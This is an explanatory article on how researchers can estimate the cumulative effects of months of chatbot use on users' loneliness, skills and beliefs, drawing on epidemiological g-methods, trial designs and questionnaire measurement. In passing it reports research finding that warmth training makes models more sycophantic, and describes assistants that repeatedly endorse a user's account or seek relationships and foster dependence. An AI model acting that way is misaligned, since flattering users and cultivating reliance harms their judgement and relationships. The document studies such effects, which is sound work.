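# Measuring the cumulative effects of long-term AI assistant use on people

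## Why the effects of long-term use are hard to measure

The cumulative effect of an AI assistant on a person is the difference that months or years of use make to what that person believes, feels and can do. The assistants covered here are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companion apps built for conversation. Most methods for estimating this effect come from epidemiology and biostatistics, where researchers have spent four decades studying exposures that last for years and change over time, such as factory dust or drugs for a chronic disease.

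According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 24% of US adults said in February 2026 that they use AI chatbots at least once a day, but safety tests mostly look at single replies or single conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that harm could build up through replies that each look acceptable. For example, an assistant might confirm the same account of a quarrel over many sessions, until the user finds it hard to consider other interpretations. They offer this as a scenario to investigate, without data, and acknowledge that repetition can also strengthen learning or give useful support, so it is still unclear whether the effect is harmful or beneficial.

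### One user over a year

Nora, a hypothetical user, moves to a new city in January and knows nobody there. She is lonely, so she talks to a chatbot most evenings. These conversations may change how lonely she is. They might give her the confidence to call a colleague, or take up time she would have spent in a choir. Her loneliness at the end of June then affects how much she uses the chatbot from July to December. In December, a researcher measures her loneliness and wants to know how the year of use affected it.

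Measuring how a year of AI use affected Nora's loneliness means comparing her loneliness in December with what it would have been under another pattern of use, such as hardly any. Each of these is a potential outcome, the outcome a person would have under a given pattern of use, whether or not that pattern happened. Y(heavy, heavy) denotes Nora's December loneliness after heavy use in both halves of the year, and Y(light, light) denotes it after light use in both. The effect on Nora is the difference between the two, which nobody can compute because she lives through at most one of them. Even if use is classified only as heavy or light, there are four possible patterns over two half-years and 4,096 over twelve months.

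Studies therefore estimate averages over many people. *Estimate Time-Varying Exposure Effects via Ensemble Learning-based Marginal Structural Model* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2025) does this for sleep, using a cohort of 11,868 adolescents. It compares what the average cognitive score would have been if everyone had slept too little at each of two visits with what it would have been if everyone had slept enough at both.

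Comparisons between people can be confounded, which happens when some factor affects both use and the outcome. Lonely people may use chatbots more, and people who are lonely in January tend to still be lonely in December. In that case, heavy users would end the year lonelier than light users even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Comparing people who began the year equally lonely would address this, but it would not remove confounding by other factors.

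But loneliness changes during the year, and it affects both later use and the final outcome, which makes it a time-varying confounder. In Nora's case, earlier use may also change loneliness, which then affects later use. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback, where "treatment" means whatever exposure is under study. The review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the standard example, HIV care before 2016. Doctors started antiretroviral drugs once a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had dropped below a threshold. The drugs raised the count, which then affected both later treatment and the patient's health. Li and colleagues describe the same problem with AI use. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to it because of the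 isolation, or both.

### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Suppose a researcher measures people's loneliness in January, June and December and their chatbot use in each half of the year, but leaves the June loneliness measurement out of the analysis. Some people are lonelier by June for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as losing a job in the spring. They use the chatbot more from July and are still lonelier in December. The researcher then mistakes the lasting effect of the job loss for an effect of chatbot use in the second half of the year.

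Adding June loneliness to the regression means comparing people who were equally lonely in June. This is the right adjustment for use from July onwards, but a mistake for use from January to June. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons. The first is that early use may affect December loneliness by changing June loneliness, and comparing people with the same June loneliness removes that part of the effect. If the chatbot made Nora lonelier by June and that loneliness persisted, the regression would show no effect of early use.

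The other reason is collider bias, which is harder to see. Suppose that heavy early use makes people lonelier in June, and that so does a bereavement the researcher never recorded. Among people who were equally and very lonely in June, light early users must on average have more of the other causes of loneliness, including bereavement, because heavy use didn't contribute to theirs. The grief lasts into the autumn, so light users end the year lonelier on average, and heavy early use looks protective within this group.

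If early use had eased loneliness, the bias would run the other way. Heavy users who were still very lonely in June would be the people with the most other problems, so the chatbot would look harmful. In this simple set-up, where the effects of the causes add together, the bias runs opposite to the true effect in both cases. *Using generalized linear models to implement g-estimation for survival data* (Seaman, Keogh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two faults in standard regression adjustment.

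The problem arises because June loneliness confounds the effect of late use and is also a mediator, a step on the causal path, for early use. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* made this point about time-varying exposures in 2005. A single regression must either include or omit the June measurement, so it cannot correctly estimate the effects of both halves of the year, which the effect of the whole year's use requires. Measuring loneliness every week would not help by itself, since it would only produce more variables with the same two roles. G-methods, James Robins's family of methods for treatment-confounder feedback, avoid the problem by treating each period separately. They are the g-formula, inverse probability weighting and g-estimation.

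### Three assumptions

G-methods rely on three assumptions to estimate the effect of a pattern of use from records of what people chose to do. Zhao and colleagues state these assumptions in symbols for exposures over time. For Nora's year, let A₁ and A₂ be use in the first and second halves, L₀ and L₁ everything on record by January and by June (including loneliness), Y loneliness in December, and (a₁, a₂) a particular pattern of use.

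Consistency is the assumption that the outcome observed under a pattern of use is the potential outcome for that pattern, so if A₁ = a₁ and A₂ = a₂, then Y = Y(a₁, a₂). This requires a precise definition of the pattern. "An hour a day with a chatbot" covers both Nora's evening talks and a student's coding questions, and there is little reason to expect the two to affect loneliness in the same way. The product also changes. Li and colleagues point out that memory defaults and system instructions can alter how a fixed model behaves across sessions, and over a year the provider will probably replace the model too. A related assumption is that one person's outcome does not depend on other people's use. It fails if Nora's one friend in the city starts spending evenings with a chatbot instead of with her.

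Exchangeability, also called no unmeasured confounding, is the assumption that, given the recorded past, a person's use at each step is unrelated to their potential outcomes. In symbols, Y(a₁, a₂) is independent of A₁ given L₀, and independent of A₂ given L₀, L₁ and A₁ = a₁. Suppose Nora's mother falls ill in July, and the illness leads Nora to talk to the chatbot more and makes her lonelier in December. If nobody recorded the illness, the analysis would wrongly attribute her loneliness to her chatbot use.

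Chat logs are large, but they are of limited help with this because they leave out events in the user's life and advice from other people. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that a user may be in a psychological state without ever voicing signs of it. Medicine has the same difficulty even with much better records. *Instrumental variable approaches for estimating time-varying treatment effects in comparative effectiveness research* describes important confounders as often inconsistently measured, incomplete or missing. No check on the recorded data can prove that exchangeability holds.

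Positivity requires that people with every relevant history have some chance of each pattern of use being compared. For the second half of Nora's year, the probability of A₂ = a₂ given L₀, L₁ and A₁ = a₁ must be above zero. An employee whose company runs all its customer letters through an assistant has no chance of going without it, so researchers cannot use records of such employees to estimate what six months without it would have done to their writing. A probability close to zero is also a problem. If almost everyone who was very lonely in June kept using the chatbot heavily, the estimate for stopping depends on a few unusual people. Researchers can at least check the data for this problem. The Pew survey found that half of US adults do not use chatbots, but that only helps if enough of them have histories like those of the daily users.

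### What randomisation guarantees, and for how long

A researcher could instead toss a coin for each person in January and give the chatbot to those who get heads. The toss is unrelated to anyone's loneliness, grief or plans, so the two groups are alike on average in everything that came before it, recorded or not. This secures exchangeability for the assignment without requiring any measurements. It also secures positivity, because everyone had a known chance of landing in either group. It does not help with consistency, because the effect of "having a chatbot" is only as well defined as the chatbot.

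Random assignment makes it fair to compare everyone given the chatbot with everyone not given it. The difference between the two groups is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a condition, regardless of what people then do. The comparison is as fair after ten years as after a week, provided the researcher can still measure everyone. Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can bias it, most obviously when one condition leads the people it suits least to drop out.

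Randomisation supports only comparisons between the conditions in a trial. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, and excluded anyone who missed a session. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier sessions, or one with a profile drawn from an intake survey. This supports the paper's comparisons among the three designs. The paper also concludes that repeated exposure, more than personalisation, changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. That conclusion has weaker support because no group went without a chatbot. Participants also answered questionnaires and discussed a new topic each day, either of which could have contributed to the changes.

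Over longer periods, the main difficulty is that people make their own choices after random assignment. Some of those given the chatbot stop using it, and some of the others download one. The intention-to-treat comparison remains fair, but it now measures the effect of being offered a chatbot more than the effect of using one. Any comparison by actual use is observational again, with all the feedback described above. Li and colleagues cite a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues as an example. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial did not randomise the amount of use, so people who were already doing badly may have used the chatbot more.

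Medical trials have the same problem whenever patients change treatment partway through. In ALTA-1L, a lung cancer trial, control patients switched treatment, and *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* explains why standard regression could not show what would have happened if they had not switched. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* deals with switching in ACCORD, a diabetes trial. The variable that caused difficulty there was HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, which responded to earlier treatment and was linked to later treatment, much like Nora's loneliness in June. The alternative to adjusting for switching afterwards is to randomise participants again during the study, as in a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART).

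### Where the methods come from

The theory began with factory workers. Occupational epidemiologists knew that the workers most exposed to a hazard could look deceptively healthy. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains that the workers least susceptible to the hazard stay in the job longest and so accumulate the most exposure. This is called the healthy worker survivor effect, and employment plays the same role in it as loneliness does in Nora's year. Exposure can make a worker ill enough to leave, leaving ends the exposure, and those who leave have different health prospects from those who stay. A similar effect presumably occurs with chatbots. People whom a chatbot makes miserable may quit, and a survey of those still using it after two years would then find mostly contented users.

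In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins published a paper on mortality studies with a sustained exposure period. It introduced the g-formula, which estimates the effect of an exposure history under this kind of feedback. Over the next fifteen years or so, he and his colleagues developed two other methods, g-estimation and inverse probability weighting. Researchers later applied these methods to industrial workers. *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers* used the g-formula to compare mortality under a few hypothetical levels of exposure, as a trial would. These methods are more sensitive to wrongly specified models than ordinary regression is.

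The feedback can differ between groups in the same workforce. In *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers*, Lee, Jeong and Kim (2025) found that among 93,918 South Korean workers, the association between earlier radiation exposure and employment status ran in opposite directions for men and women. The hazard ratios were 1.06 for men and 0.82 for women, where 1 would mean no association. Loneliness and chatbot use may also affect each other in different directions for different people.

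In the early 2000s, the statistician Susan Murphy extended the theory, which had dealt with histories of exposure, to rules for choosing the next step. A treatment regime is a rule that sets how a person uses an assistant, or how the assistant behaves, at every point in time. In a dynamic treatment regime, the next step depends on what has happened to the person so far. For example, an assistant might suggest ringing a friend whenever the user's loneliness has risen for two weeks. Murphy published a method for estimating the best such rule in 2003, and in 2005 she described the SMART (sequential multiple assignment randomised trial), a way of gathering data to build one.

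Researchers have only recently called for studies of AI use over comparable periods. In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues urged researchers in natural language processing to measure long-term cognitive, epistemic, socio-affective and clinical changes in users. They found that the available evidence comes from either randomised trials, which typically last weeks, or field data, which capture natural use but cannot support causal claims and mostly belong to the companies. In October Li and colleagues argued that a system should not be called safe for sustained use merely because no sampled reply was unacceptable. They asked for baselines, repeated assessments and, where feasible, comparisons that vary one response policy or memory practice at a time.

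Both are position papers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest analysing long records with text classifiers, cognitive models and the mathematics of dynamic systems. These methods could describe how Nora changed over her year and perhaps identify the month in which things got worse. But we can't tell from a better description of that year whether she would have changed in the same way without the chatbot, because that is a question about potential outcomes.

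## Stating which effect is to be measured

"The effect of a year of chatbot use" could mean any of several quantities. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, defines the average effect of a one-time treatment as the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. When people can start or stop every month, the average effect is "not uniquely defined", because researchers could compare any two patterns of treatment. Nora's year has 4,096 possible monthly patterns of use and non-use, which form more than eight million pairs, each with its own effect. A researcher therefore has to choose an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, before choosing a method.

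### Six effects of long-term use

Let Y be loneliness in December, 1 a month of use, 0 a month without use, and E the average over the population of interest.

The easiest effect to estimate is that of being given an assistant, called the intention-to-treat effect. If Z is 1 for people assigned an assistant and 0 for the rest, and Y is the outcome, this effect is E[Y(Z = 1)] − E[Y(Z = 0)]. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for decisions about deploying AI at scale, where some people will ignore the tool or use only part of it.

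The effect on people who use the tool can be much larger than the effect of offering it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare trial that randomised patients' access to a chatbot. Only 17.1% of those offered the chatbot used it. Among these patients, using it raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 16.1 percentage points, roughly five times the effect of the offer. Researchers usually calculate such a figure by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in uptake between the groups. This assumes that the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it, and that nobody did the opposite of what they were assigned.

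That calculation is poorly suited to a year of use. *Causal Inference* applies it mostly to treatments that are yes-or-no and fixed in time. Someone who stopped in February and someone who chatted every night until December would both count as users, and the result would describe neither pattern of use.

Comparing always using with never using means estimating E[Y(1, 1, …, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0, …, 0)]. Most people probably have this comparison in mind, but few real decisions would move anyone from one extreme to the other. *Dynamic Treatment Effects under Functional Longitudinal Studies* (2024) lists less extreme alternatives, such as changing everyone's dose by a set amount or multiplying everyone's odds of treatment. For chatbots, a researcher might estimate the effect of cutting daily use by 20 minutes, or of halving the odds that a person opens the app on a given day, which would turn an even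 chance into a one-in-three chance. A usage limit or a redesign could plausibly produce changes like these.

The effect of cumulative dose is E[Y(e)] − E[Y(e′)], where e and e′ are two total amounts of use, such as 300 hours and 50 hours over the year.

Comparing one assistant design with another means estimating E[Y(π)] − E[Y(π′)], where π and π′ are two versions of the assistant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 UK adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how strongly the model tried to build a relationship with the user. Average emotional health was the same with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Everyone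 in this comparison used a chatbot, as in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, so the result covers only the difference between designs.

Comparing two dynamic treatment regimes, d and d′, means estimating E[Y(d)] − E[Y(d′)].

The last effect is that of stopping after long use. For people who have used a chatbot for eleven months, it is E[Y(1, …, 1, 0)] − E[Y(1, …, 1, 1)]. Use and stopping can both raise loneliness, so the effect of stopping can't be read as the effect of use with the sign reversed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average December loneliness on a 100-point scale would be 40 after a year without the chatbot, 46 after a full year of use, and 50 after eleven months of use and one month without. Stopping raises loneliness by 4 points, which makes the chatbot appear to help, even though a year of use raises loneliness by 6 points compared with never using it. The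 10-point difference between stopping and never starting is carryover, the part of an earlier period's effect that is still present in a later period.

### Writing a regime as a sequence of rules

A static regime is a schedule that is the same for everyone, such as "use the chatbot every other month". *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines a dynamic regime as a sequence of decision rules d = (d₁, …, d_K), one for each decision point. Each rule takes in the person's recorded history and past treatments, and returns the next treatment.

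Imagine a coding assistant for programming students who take a monthly test of unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task with no assistant available. The assistant gives answers freely until a student's score falls below baseline, and from then on it gives hints first. If S₀ is the baseline score and Sⱼ the score at the end of month j, the rules are:

- For month 1, d₁ = answers.
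- For each later month j, dⱼ(S₀, …, Sⱼ₋₁) = hints first if any of S₁, …, Sⱼ₋₁ is below S₀, and answers otherwise.

A student with a baseline of 70 and monthly scores of 74, 71, 68 and 73 gets answers for three months, then hints first from the fourth month on because the third score was below baseline. If the rule used only the latest score, the student would get answers again in month 5. That would be a different regime with its own effect, as would a rule that switches to hints only after a drop of five points. The five-point rule might be better, because one bad morning can push a score below baseline.

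A researcher could compare this regime with giving answers all year by estimating E[Y(d)] − E[Y(answers, …, answers)], where Y is now the test score at the end of the year. Every student in the d group follows the same regime, even though some never see a hint and others see hints from month 2. Comparing students who got hints with students who didn't would be a mistake, because the hints went to those whose scores had fallen. Comparing regimes written in advance is also less work than searching for the best one.

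Authors define "dynamic" differently. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Longitudinal Data* (2024) calls a rule dynamic if it depends on any recorded characteristic, but notes that others call a rule static if it depends only on baseline information. A rule that gives hints all year to students who start with low scores is dynamic under the first definition and static under the second.

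The coding example is a rule for the assistant. A rule for the user might be "if you have felt lonelier for two weeks, stop using the chatbot for a week". Researchers can program an assistant to follow a rule, but they can only ask, pay or persuade a user to follow one. A rule for the assistant also leaves the user free to respond. Students who dislike hints may use the assistant less, or get their answers from another chatbot, and any resulting change in their scores is part of the effect of the hints regime. To exclude that change, a researcher would have to define the outcome under a joint regime for assistant and user, such as an hour a day with the hints-first assistant and no other chatbot. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish what the system does (repeated endorsement) from changes in use (more frequent advice-seeking) and outcomes (lower satisfaction with human relationships).

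### Fresh and Shin's estimands for AI conversations

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, set out nine effects that researchers could choose to measure within a single conversation. Their running example is an experiment on whether talking politics with a civil or an uncivil chatbot changes people's views of democratic institutions. They treat the chatbot as a policy, a sequence of rules that turn the conversation so far into the next message or probabilities for possible messages. Such a policy is a dynamic treatment regime on the scale of seconds.

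| Estimand | What differs between the two cases | What would identify the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The condition the researcher assigns | Random assignment |
| Opening message | The chatbot's first message | Randomising that message |
| Policy | The rules behind all the chatbot's messages | Randomising the policy and running it the same way for everyone |
| Message, given the history | One message, after an identical conversation so far | Randomising the message, or assuming the history captures all confounding |
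| Whole conversation | The full exchange | Assuming that people's conversations are as good as random |
| Feature | A property of the exchange, such as incivility | Separating the property from everything that comes with it |
| Dosage | The accumulated amount of a feature, such as the number of uncivil turns | Separating the accumulated feature from everything that comes with it |
| Message, in similar contexts | One message, after conversations that are alike in some respect, such as hostility | Randomising the message, or assuming the chosen summary captures all confounding |
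| Average message effect | One message, averaged over the contexts in which people encounter it | Estimating the effect in each context and how common the context is |

The last two estimands in the table are there because almost no two conversations have identical histories. Averaging over contexts can hide how much an effect varies between them. Fresh and Shin give the example of an uncivil message that does harm in a civil conversation but has no effect in one that is already hostile. Its average effect then depends on what share of conversations are hostile.

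Researchers often randomise which chatbot people are given, then report the result as the effect of one of its features. Suppose a company randomly gives half its new users a warm chatbot and the other half a neutral one. The difference in loneliness between the two groups a year later is the effect of being given that warm chatbot instead of that neutral one. It isn't yet the effect of warmth in the conversations.

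Users help to produce their conversations, so assigning chatbots by coin toss doesn't randomly assign the conversations. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get the uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Similarly, lonely users might confide more in the warm chatbot and draw warmer replies from it. They would also tend to be lonelier a year later, whatever the chatbot did. If the researcher compared conversations scored as warm with those scored as cool, warmth would look harmful even if it had no effect.

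The other reason is that changing one feature of a chatbot often changes others. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. If users of the warm chatbot ended the year with more false beliefs, the cause could be its errors or its sycophancy. Similarly, in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the instructions for the two voice modes changed both how the chatbot sounded and what it said.

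Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's behaviour more finely by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction in the model's internal activations, at different strengths. They also checked that its replies stayed coherent. But the vector was meant to produce humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and self-disclosure all at once. Participants also rated relationship-seeking models as 13.2 points more personalised when the model had no access to their earlier chats. The trial therefore supports conclusions about the combined effect of these differences.

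A researcher could still use assignment as a nudge towards warm conversations and rescale its effect, as with chatbot uptake in the healthcare trial. This assumes that assignment affects loneliness only through warmth, which the bundling makes hard to believe, and that the warm chatbot makes nobody's conversations cooler. Fresh and Shin's more promising suggestion is to randomise the message itself at chosen points in the conversation. This measures the effect of the message at those points, which may differ from its effect elsewhere. Their framework covers one conversation at a time, but in a year-long study the relevant history would include every earlier session.

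### What counts as a dose

Kirk and colleagues use "dose" to mean how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate strength. Because the schedule of conversations was held fixed, this result does not show whether more minutes with the same model would increase attachment.

Most people would take dose to mean the amount of use, which can be counted in several ways. Minutes are a reasonable measure if the concern is time taken away from sleep or friends, but a poor one for lost practice, since a student can spend an hour getting a concept explained or two minutes getting an essay written. Counting messages comes closer to counting occasions of influence, but a single instruction can now set an agent working for hours, while a chat about a bad day may take 80 short messages.

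The number of months since someone adopted an assistant is easy to get from company records. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that longer-standing users of Claude attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the cut-off was six months, and the gap persisted after controlling for type of task, model, country and use case. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a learning curve. It could also partly reflect who signed up early and who stayed, much like the healthy worker survivor effect. Months since adoption also don't measure how much someone has used the product, since a person who signed up a year ago and has used it twice counts as a twelve-month user.

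A study of skill might do better to count the tasks a person still does alone than to measure the share delegated, because the share also depends on the total number of tasks. If a manager who writes ten letters a month unaided starts having an assistant write ten more that would otherwise not exist, the delegated share rises from zero to half, but the manager gets as much practice as before.

A total amount of use, in any unit, leaves out timing. There are 924 ways to use a chatbot in exactly six months of a year, and no reason to expect them all to have the same effect on loneliness in December. Loewinger, Levis and Pereira (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Inference for Optogenetics*, face this problem in experiments that switch an animal's neurons on and off with a laser. They define the outcome at a given dose as the simple average over all sequences with that number of stimulations.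 To find out whether an effect fades, they instead compare a single stimulation at different delays. The average over all sequences is precisely defined, but it gives unusual patterns as much weight as common ones. For chatbots, it may make more sense to compare a few realistic patterns, such as steady use and a burst followed by no use.

### The horizon and the alternative

The effect also has to be defined at a particular time. *Beyond the ATE* (Piskorz, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of dose a at time t after treatment begins as τₜ(a) = E[Yₜ(a) − Yₜ(0)]. Plotting this over time shows when an effect appears, when it peaks and how long it lasts. The definition covers only treatments that happen once or stay fixed, so for someone like Nora, a has to represent a whole pattern of use instead of a single dose.

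Measuring an effect a few weeks earlier or later can change the conclusion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones at the first session, but only 4 points more at the twentieth. Developers who tested only first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal. Over a year, the time horizon becomes harder to define because the product will probably change too. Time since last use also matters, because a writing test taken the morning after months of heavy use measures a different effect from the same test taken a month after stopping.

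Stating what people do instead of using the assistant is just as important. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on a trial with 296 first-semester students, who for two weeks either texted a randomly paired peer, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a peer reported lower loneliness. The chatbot's effect was therefore about zero compared with journaling and unfavourable compared with texting a peer. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the comparison group played word games such as Wordle.

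Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics with the model for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group who had talked to the model only once suggests a missed benefit more than harm, because the people who discussed politics had better emotional health than that group and those who discussed emotional topics had about the same. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomise people between the one-off and month-long studies.

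Without a chatbot, Nora might join a choir, watch more television or make long phone calls to old friends. A trial can prescribe one of these alternatives or let people do whatever they otherwise would. The second option is closer to ordinary life, but the effect then depends on what alternatives the participants have.

### Which study fits which effect

For the effects discussed here, the match between estimand and study is roughly as follows.

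| Effect | Study that could identify it |
|---|---|
| Being given an assistant | A trial that randomises people once and measures all of them, whatever they go on to do |
| Always using against never using | A trial in which nearly everyone keeps to their assigned condition; failing that, g-methods with good records of use and confounders |
| Cumulative dose | A trial that randomises the amount and timing of use, if people comply; failing that, g-methods |
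| One assistant design against another | A trial that randomises people between versions and keeps each version fixed |
| A dynamic treatment regime | A trial that randomises people between whole regimes, or a SMART; failing that, g-methods |
| Stopping after long use | A deactivation experiment, which pays randomly chosen existing users to stop using a product for a time |
| A particular message or behaviour | A micro-randomised trial, which randomises each participant at many moments, often hundreds of times |

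The table has no separate row for a feature such as warmth. Randomising warm replies at many moments also randomises everything else that comes with them, so the researcher also has to write warm and neutral versions that are otherwise as similar as possible.

In principle, randomising each person's use again every month could allow every comparison between patterns of use. *Causal Inference* calls this a sequentially randomised experiment and says that researchers seldom run one. In a year-long chatbot study, people would have to accept a new random assignment every month and follow it. Applying g-methods to ordinary records avoids this but requires assuming exchangeability.

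## Measuring beliefs, skills and wellbeing repeatedly

To estimate how a year of using a chatbot affected someone's loneliness, a researcher needs a measure that means the same thing at the end of the year as it did at the start. This is hard to guarantee because answering the same questions repeatedly and using a chatbot can each change a person's answers, even if the person is as lonely as before.

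The right measures depend on the effect being studied. Mitchell and colleagues sort ten long-term risks into four groups, shown here with measures that would suit each.

| Group | Risks | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Human-like attachment to the AI; emotional dependence that displaces other people | Scales of loneliness and dependence; time spent with people |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills through offloading; over-reliance and misplaced trust | Tests of unaided performance; how often people accept wrong answers |
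| Epistemic | Reinforced delusions; converging ideologies; persuasion spread over many sessions; drifting values and goals | Agreement, confidence and accuracy; scales of values |
| Clinical | New or worsened mental-health problems; compulsive use | Symptom questionnaires and interviews; scales of problematic use |

They argue that each of these risks grows with time. For example, skills fade through lack of practice, so a single conversation would not reveal the loss.

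### Wellbeing

The most common measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 statements such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I can talk to". People rate how often each applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and the researcher reverses the scores for the positive statements and adds up the ratings. Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022), in *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, judged that eleven of the statements measure social loneliness (lacking a circle to belong to), seven measure emotional loneliness (lacking close relationships), and two, including "I am an outgoing person", don't measure loneliness. The total could therefore hide an effect of chatbots. If a chatbot made someone feel understood but kept them away from their choir, their emotional loneliness might fall while their social loneliness rose, leaving the total about the same.

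Studies use different versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* used all 20 items, while Fang and colleagues used eight. Two eight-item versions exist with different items, so even scores from two studies that used eight items may not be comparable.

Maes and colleagues found little evidence on how well people's scores agree when they take the same loneliness scale twice, which matters because scores can change even when loneliness doesn't. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, initial loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4. If scores a few weeks apart had a correlation of 0.8 and nobody's loneliness changed, the difference between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 0.77 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 0.49. Roughly three people in ten would appear to change by half a point or more.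 Averaging over hundreds of people can still reveal much smaller effects, but one user's before-and-after scores are weak evidence of whether that person's loneliness changed.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of character chatbots twice, used a single item to measure life satisfaction, meaning how people judge their lives as a whole. It did the same for loneliness, social support, belonging, and positive and negative feelings. This made the survey less of a burden, which probably helps keep people in a study, but single items tend to be noisier than longer scales.

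Experience sampling asks people several times a day, usually by phone, how they feel at that moment. It could show that a person feels better for an hour after each AI chat but worse the next morning, which a single questionnaire would miss. But people skip prompts, perhaps most often when they are busy or upset, and the missing answers can bias the average. Researchers often compromise by sampling in bursts, such as one week every three months.

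Dependence on AI is harder to measure because researchers don't agree on what it is. Many scales borrow items from addiction research. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 described themselves as dependent on AI. Even these 74 disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length didn't distinguish the two groups. The scales may miss a milder dependence in which people hand over everyday thinking to AI. People may also call themselves dependent when they only mean that they use AI a lot.

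Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatbot use, because questions about missing a chatbot make little sense to someone who has not used one. Adjusting for that first score would remove any effect the assigned chatbot had already had, the same mistake as adjusting for Nora's June loneliness. Researchers can avoid this by measuring general tendencies before the trial, such as how attached people get to others, and adjusting for those instead. The average scores for dependence and problematic use were also close to the minimum of 1, at 1.45 and 1.20, so they had little room to fall.

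### When the same answer means something else

Response shift is a change in how people interpret a scale, rather than in what the scale measures. For example, after six months of nightly chats with a chatbot, Nora may count it as companionship and give a lower rating to "I lack companionship", even though she sees as few people as before. Whether this is an error depends on what the study is trying to measure. She is less lonely if loneliness means a felt lack of any company, including a chatbot's, but not if it means a felt lack of human company.

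The standards people judge themselves by can also shift. Someone whose colleagues all start using an assistant may stop agreeing that they "rely too much" on theirs, even as they use it more.

A simple model shows what this does to a score. Let xⱼₜ be a person's answer to item j at time t, and ηₜ their true loneliness:

xⱼₜ = τⱼₜ + λⱼₜηₜ + εⱼₜ

Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to loneliness, τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is random error. Measurement invariance means the relationship between answers and loneliness stays the same over time. If τ falls by half a point on four items because people now count chatbots as company, the total score falls by two points even though loneliness (η) has not changed.

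Researchers test for invariance by fitting a series of stricter models. The first requires only that the same items belong together at each time (configural invariance). The next holds each λ constant (metric invariance), which is needed to compare associations, and the last also holds each τ constant (scalar invariance), which is needed to compare averages. *Cross-lagged analysis of the effect of adolescent loneliness on collective responsibility* used typical cut-offs for its two waves, accepting a stricter model if the comparative fit index changed by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, changed by no more than 0.015.

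These tests sometimes fail. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* used a five-item Norwegian version of the UCLA scale, and two of the items were not invariant over time. One was "I can find companionship when I want it", which is among the items a chatbot seems most likely to affect. The usual remedy is to drop such items, or let their values of τ and λ vary, and check whether the conclusion changes. *The Longitudinal Association Between Disability and Loneliness Among Older Adults in China* points out that this is impossible with a single item, because there is nothing to compare it with. The short survey in *Living with AI Companions* therefore has this limitation as well as extra noise.

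An invariance test can also miss a shift in people's standards that affects every item in proportion to its loading λ, since this looks the same as a real change in loneliness. Researchers can check for such a shift by asking people in December how lonely they were in January and comparing the answers with their January ratings. A difference may mean that their standards have changed, or that they misremember January. Researchers can also have everyone rate the same descriptions of fictional people each time. If Nora rates a lonely man in one of these descriptions as less lonely in December than she did in January, her standard has probably changed.

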